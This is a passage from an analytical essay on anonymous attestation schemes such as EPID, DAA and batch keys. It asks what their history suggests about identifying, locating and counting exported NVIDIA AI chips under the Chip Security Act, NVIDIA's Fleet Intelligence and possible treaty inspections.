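These few cases are well-documented schemes from large companies and standards bodies, so they are not a random sample, and less prominent failures may have left no public record. They are also not independent, because DAA, ECDAA and EPID share much of their mathematics and Brickell helped invent both DAA and EPID. Any pattern among them can suggest causes but cannot give a rate of failure.

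The cryptography does not explain the outcomes well. EPID was the most complicated of the anonymous signatures and its revocation required the most computation, yet Intel distributed billions of keys and ran a service for SGX for years. No one used ECDAA, although its revocation required less computation. Complexity may still have discouraged browser developers, who would have had to add unfamiliar mathematics to software that already handled ordinary certificates.

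Defaults and requirements are a better explanation. Phone makers had to install Google's batch keys, and later had to support remote provisioning. EPID was at first the only attestation that Intel supported on SGX. ECDAA was one of several options, so websites and authenticator manufacturers could each wait for the other to support it, and neither had much reason to go first. But a company can drop a default it has set, as Intel did with EPID.

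A scheme's survival seems to depend more on having one party that must keep the whole system running and has a continuing reason to do so. Google controls Android's requirements, issues the certificates and needs attestation to work on phones owned by private individuals. Intel was in a similar position with SGX until it stopped putting SGX in new PCs, and its remaining customers had less need for anonymity. Standards bodies described what each party could do in DAA and ECDAA, but could not make anyone issue or accept credentials.

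An intermediary makes anonymity easier for such a party to maintain. Google can revoke certificates and repair whole classes of phones with standard tools, and honest phones do not have to prove anything about other phones' signatures. WebAuthn's developers also recognise this approach. Birgisson (2023) distinguishes shared batch keys from a trust model that uses an "Anonymization CA". But an intermediary is not enough by itself. The TPM had a Privacy-CA as an alternative to DAA, and Intel still saw few services for general use.

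Shared keys fit this explanation least well. They have the worst method of revocation and need no intermediary, yet Android relied on them through several versions, and in January 2023 Birgisson still described Android's key attestation as using batch keys. They were easy to build, and their main drawback appeared only when a key leaked. A scheme can apparently last for years with poor revocation if leaks are rare or the company in charge is willing to tolerate them.

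## What does the case suggest about anonymous attestation of AI chips?

Much of the AI industry runs its models on NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs), and attestation already identifies each of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA's attestation guides describe no anonymous alternative. Anyone who wants AI chips to have an anonymous scheme like the one Intel gave up would first have to get it built.

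### How NVIDIA's GPUs identify themselves

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces attestation on an H100, NVIDIA's first GPU with support for confidential computing, by intercepting the software that communicates with it. During manufacture, NVIDIA fuses a unique Device Identity Key into each GPU and issues a certificate for the key. When the GPU starts, it derives an attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, then certifies the attestation key with the identity key.

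A verifier receives a chain of five certificates from the attestation key through the device's certificate to NVIDIA's root. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could have supplied a false one. If the chain is valid, the verifier requests a signed report containing 64 measurement records from the GPU and compares the records with NVIDIA's reference values.

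*EnclaveX* (2026) describes NVIDIA's chain alongside Intel's. The two are built in much the same way: a permanent secret in the hardware is used to authenticate a key that signs the evidence. However, Intel's PCK changes when a platform reaches a new security level, while NVIDIA's identity key never changes.

Developers can recognise a GPU from the token that summarises a successful check, without reading the certificates. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the token includes the hardware model, the driver and firmware versions, and a "ueid", the field that the token standard reserves for an identifier unique to one device. The oldest version of the token also lists a separate GPU identifier.

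The GPU's confidential mode works only with a processor that protects whole virtual machines, such as one with Intel's TDX. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the verifier checks a TDX quote together with the GPU's report. A TDX quote normally comes with a PCK certificate, which contains the host machine's PPID, so an anonymous GPU signature would hide little. An anonymous scheme for AI servers would need to cover both chips, which usually come from different companies.

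### Who checks a GPU, and what NVIDIA learns

NVIDIA's *Integration Options* lists three ways to check a GPU. Customers can send the evidence to NVIDIA's cloud service, check it on their own machine, or run a product called Trust Outpost on their premises. Trust Outpost stores NVIDIA's reference values and certificate statuses locally. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* says it is meant for isolated networks and for organisations with strict rules about where their data goes, and that customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to use it. Intel's Trust Authority also verifies NVIDIA GPUs, but its local verifier still gets reference values and certificate statuses from NVIDIA.

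NVIDIA can learn more from a revocation check than Intel does under DCAP. Intel publishes a complete certificate revocation list (CRL), which verifiers download and search locally. NVIDIA uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which the verifier sends one certificate's serial number and the service returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown", as NVIDIA's *API Documentation* shows. NVIDIA can therefore tell which GPU a verifier is checking, and when, even if the verifier does everything else locally.

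NVIDIA may also know which customer is making an attestation request. In an advisory, NVIDIA said its attestation services would require an access key from 15 August 2025. NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide*, which is undated, still describes the key as optional but says it will become compulsory. With compulsory keys, NVIDIA would know roughly what Intel knew about the developers who used IAS, plus the identity of each chip.

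Revoking one GPU is simple. NVIDIA has offered status checks for H100 device certificates since July 2023, according to NVIDIA's *Releases*. In its published example, the result of a check is valid for one day, so a verifier that stores results would not rely on an old one for long. The token includes the reason for a revocation, and a warning for the developer if NVIDIA has only put the certificate on hold.

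The owner of a revoked GPU has fewer options than the owner of an SGX machine, who can install an update and get a new certificate after a TCB recovery. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that users stop using the affected device or software and replace it.

### The push to locate exported chips

In the United States, the main proposals for overseeing AI chips concern smuggling to China. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. By November, the Senate had added the act to its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that the last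 lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed had agreed to include the act in the bill's final text, which Congress had not yet passed.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's version of the bill. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad, so that officials can reliably verify whether anyone has diverted them. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, including periodic audits. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, company declarations, and location signals from the chip itself. The wording Rehman quotes neither requires nor forbids hiding a chip's identity.

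NVIDIA has moved faster than Congress. In December 2025, it presented its software for monitoring fleets of GPUs as an optional service. On 30 November 2026, it said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software, now called Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software already monitored more than 100,000 GPUs. NVIDIA will use it to verify the identity and location of GPUs during inspections by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. NVIDIA has not disclosed any penalties for refusing or given a start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

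Fleet Intelligence relies on the identifiable attestation described above. A program on each server collects the GPU's signed evidence, and NVIDIA's cloud service checks it daily or on demand. NVIDIA says this works on its two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, so it is unclear how NVIDIA would establish the identity of an older GPU during an inspection.

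Privacy has played a small part in the public argument. The industry association to which NVIDIA belongs objected on engineering grounds, calling the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that location checks by ping protect privacy "without enabling government surveillance". Whether they do depends on how the chips sign their replies. A ping gives only a rough location, but if a chip signs every reply with a permanent key, whoever runs the system can follow it from site to site and count how many chips an owner has in each region.

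### Can an inspector locate and count chips without naming them?

In a ping-based check, a server at a known location sends the chip a random number and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond must come from no more than 100 km away. An operator can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem nearer. Voltgrid News cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre in Washington, that the check is accurate to about 20 miles at best.

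The time a chip spends signing would look like extra distance. Brickell and Li's upper figure for an EPID signature, 20 milliseconds, would add 2,000 km. To avoid this, the chip could use an anonymous signature to agree on a secret with the server beforehand, then use that secret to answer the timed challenge quickly. Anonymity is therefore compatible with locating a chip, but it is harder to reconcile with counting chips.

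Suppose an exporter ships 10,000 GPUs to a data centre in Malaysia, and an inspector wants to confirm each month that they are still there. He sends 10,000 challenges and receives 10,000 valid signatures from the right place. Because the signatures are unlinkable, he cannot tell whether they came from 10,000 chips or from one. At 20 milliseconds per signature, one chip could produce them all in 200 seconds, and the other 9,999 could be in another country.

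Sending all the challenges at once does not solve the problem, because an EPID signer can do nearly all the work before it sees the message. If each signature took 20 milliseconds after the challenge arrived and the inspector allowed 100, one chip could produce only five, so 10,000 answers would prove that at least 2,000 chips were present. But a chip that had prepared in advance could answer many more challenges in that time, and the inspector would not know how many.

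An inspector can avoid counting the same chip twice by using a basename, the agreed value that makes one chip's EPID signatures linkable. If every chip has to sign under "December 2026 inspection", each chip produces a single pseudonym however many challenges it answers, so 10,000 different pseudonyms show that 10,000 different keys are in use. If the inspector changes the basename in January, all the pseudonyms change, and he cannot tell which of January's chips were there in December.

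Inspectors at different sites would have to use the same basename in the same month. Otherwise, an owner could move chips from one data centre to another and have them counted twice.

The number of pseudonyms is still only a minimum for the number of chips. An owner with 12,000 chips can leave 2,000 switched off or disconnected, and the inspector will see only 10,000 pseudonyms. This is a serious problem for a treaty that limits how many chips a state may run, because the state would want a low count. The problem does not arise under export controls, where the owner has to account for chips that the exporter has already declared.

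The inspector also counts keys rather than physical chips, so whoever holds the group's issuing key could create 600 false members to stand in for 600 missing chips.

| What an inspector wants to know | Unlinkable signatures | Pseudonyms that change every month | Permanent identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a genuine chip at this site? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How many chips answered? | No | Yes, if nobody has created false keys | Yes, on the same condition |
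| Are they the same chips as last month? | No | No | Yes |
| Who bought a chip that turned up elsewhere? | No | No | Yes, from the manufacturer's sales records |

If only 9,400 pseudonyms come back, the inspector knows that 600 chips are missing but not which ones. He can fine the owner or stop further exports, but he cannot give customs officers a list of serial numbers.

### How much cover does a large group give?

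In a large EPID group made up mainly of PCs, concealing which chip signed an attestation also concealed the chip's owner. It would do so less reliably for AI chips, because companies buy them in bulk. NVIDIA says its cloud service alone runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

Suppose a group contains 100,000 AI chips. One operator owns 60,000 of them, and 40 smaller companies own 1,000 each. Anyone who guesses that an anonymous signature came from the large operator will be right 60% of the time. The chance that two randomly chosen chips have the same owner is 0.6² + 40 × 0.01², or about 36%. In a group split equally among three companies, the chance would be 33%, so by this measure the larger number of owners hides a chip's owner slightly less well than three equal ones would.

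The small companies also have less anonymity from the large operator, because it knows which signatures its own chips made. When it sees any other signature, it can rule out its own 60,000 chips, which leaves 40,000 possible signers.

Counting pseudonyms makes the problem worse, because the count can reveal a site's owner even though each signature is anonymous. Suppose an inspector who does not know who runs a site sees 5,000 different pseudonyms there. None of the small companies has that many chips, so either the large operator runs the site or several companies share it.

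Software versions can have the same effect, because a GPU's report shows its driver and firmware versions. If the large operator updates all 60,000 chips in one night and everyone else waits a month, the new version number identifies its chips for that month. A scheme could avoid this by reporting only that a chip meets the required security level.

The manufacturer could also mix owners more evenly by assigning chips to groups at random. If one operator owned 60,000 of a million chips worldwide, each group of 100,000 would contain only about 6,000 of its chips. But if the operator owned 60% of all the chips the scheme covered, it would own about 60% of every group, and larger groups would not help.

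Anonymous signatures also don't hide physical differences between chips. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses small differences in the timing of a GPU's memory to identify the chip, without NVIDIA's keys or special privileges. This suggests that a customer who can run programs on a GPU may be able to recognise it again, even if its signatures are anonymous. The method is aimed at tenants of a consumer Blackwell card, so it does not show that an inspector could identify a data-centre GPU from outside.

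### Why Intel's experience may repeat itself

The customers for AI chips are largely the same cloud companies that wanted more control over SGX attestation and had little need for anonymity. The AI servers they buy often have Intel processors that sign identifiable quotes.

Some of them also want to check evidence locally, and NVIDIA offers Trust Outpost for this, using identifiable certificates. As with DCAP, local checking doesn't require an anonymous signature scheme.

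Governments also push for identifiable AI chips, a pressure that hardly affected SGX. Officials who find a smuggled GPU in a data centre in China want to know who bought it, and a permanent identifier lets them trace the sale. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the Chip Security Act, has said that every chip leaving the country "should be tagged". CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the bill as introduced would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, which is much easier to do for a chip they can identify.

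The Chip Security Act would reveal where chips are but could not disable them. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, plans to propose a law under which every advanced processor would need a licence and would have to verify it before going online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). A chip could in principle prove anonymously that it held a licence, but officials who wanted to cancel the licence of one stolen chip would face the same difficulty that Intel faced with the SigRL.

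Buyers show little sign of resisting. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that supplies AI servers in Malaysia, told Martin that he worried about delays and about "vilifying an entire region", but that his company would install Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval. He speaks for one supplier with a business to protect, so his view is weak evidence about owners in general. But it does show why a buyer might accept identification without much argument, since the seller can refuse to ship.

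### Why AI chips may turn out differently

Intel's customers had no reason to fear that an enemy would read their quotes. Rival states that agreed to limit AI computing would have that fear, because each would have to let the other check its chips. A list of serial numbers with locations would show where a state had concentrated its computing power and how it moved that power. It could also help an adversary choose targets or trace suppliers.

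Fleet Intelligence, for example, requires data centres outside the United States to run software that reports to an American company, which will share the results with an American agency. A neocloud may accept this as a condition of buying GPUs, but a foreign government is less likely to accept it for its own AI programme.

Suspicion can also lead a state to demand more identification. An inspector who expects cheating may want serial numbers to catch a chip that appears at two sites or disappears between visits. Monthly pseudonyms would address duplicate appearances but only partly address disappearances. Whether a rival state would accept them would depend on bargaining, and no such agreement has yet tested this.

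Ordinary owners may have commercial reasons for secrecy, because the size and location of a company's fleet indicate how large a model it could train and where it plans to expand. NVIDIA offers Trust Outpost to customers with strict rules on data, and it published the source code of its Fleet Intelligence program so that customers can audit what the program sends. Both suggest that some customers care what NVIDIA learns about them, but neither shows that they want anonymous signatures.

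Above all, a law or treaty could require something customers would not choose to buy. The Chip Security Act attempts this. In March 2026 the industry association doubted that the Act's requirements were feasible, yet Foster says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when asked to confirm this. By the end of November NVIDIA had announced a location requirement of its own. If manufacturers object that anonymous attestation is impractical, legislators will have some reason to check the claim, especially since Intel ran such a scheme for years.

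A law could also require chips to be traceable by the manufacturer's own government but anonymous to foreign inspectors. NVIDIA already knows which chip it sold to whom, so its government could trace smuggled chips. For inspections, an anonymising service could check a GPU's permanent certificate and issue a credential that shows only that the chip is genuine and within the agreement.

The two arguments largely agree about the market, since neither gives reason to expect customers to pay for anonymity. They differ over whether anyone with the power to compel manufacturers will want it. So far, the governments and companies exercising that power have wanted to identify chips. The one-year deadline in the Chip Security Act also favours the identifiable keys that GPUs already have over an anonymous scheme that nobody has built for them.

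### Conditions for an anonymous scheme to last

The conditions below are inferences from Intel's experience, the schemes on other devices and the examples above. Nobody has tested them on AI chips.

Anonymous attestation will last only if a party with influence over the manufacturer keeps insisting on it. When Intel closed IAS, no customer or regulator could make Intel keep it running. A state that had agreed to inspections only on condition of anonymity would have that power, because it could withdraw its consent. A general preference for privacy among chip owners would probably not be enough, since manufacturers can meet most of the owners' other needs with certificates.

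Verifiers must be able to check signatures themselves, because a state is unlikely to send evidence about its chips to a company in a rival state, or to trust that company's verdict. The manufacturer would therefore have to let anyone download the group's public key, the reference values and the revocation data. NVIDIA's OCSP service would not be suitable, because each request identifies a chip. Local verification would also let verifiers keep checking signatures if the manufacturer closed its service. SGX developers could not do this with EPID quotes after IAS closed.

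Revocation has to work without identifying chips and without the growing burden of a SigRL. The simplest way is to let credentials expire. Each chip could be required to renew its anonymous credential every month from an approved location, signing the request under that month's basename. The 600 missing chips in the earlier example could not renew from Malaysia, so their credentials would lapse within a month, even if nobody had identified them.

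Expiry can also expose a copied key. If a thief and the rightful owner both try to renew with it, their requests will carry the same pseudonym. An issuer that collects all the month's requests before granting any can refuse both, and the owner can then identify the chip to get it readmitted. Expiry would limit the damage from theft but not end it, because a thief who keeps the original chip offline would send the only renewal request and could keep renewing from near the approved site.

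Finally, somebody has to pay for maintenance as long as the chips are in use. Even identifiable attestation needs it. In NVIDIA's published example, the certificate used to sign status responses was valid for three years and expired on 31 October 2026. An anonymous scheme would also need new credentials every month, new reference values for each firmware release, and repairs when researchers find flaws.

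Funding for an anonymous attestation scheme should not depend on sales of new chips that use it, as support for EPID on SGX seems to have done. A treaty could instead fund an independent body through a charge paid when each chip is sold. To keep the scheme running after the manufacturer stopped supporting it, that body would need its own copies of the group keys, software and reference values, and a right to have the manufacturer sign new firmware.
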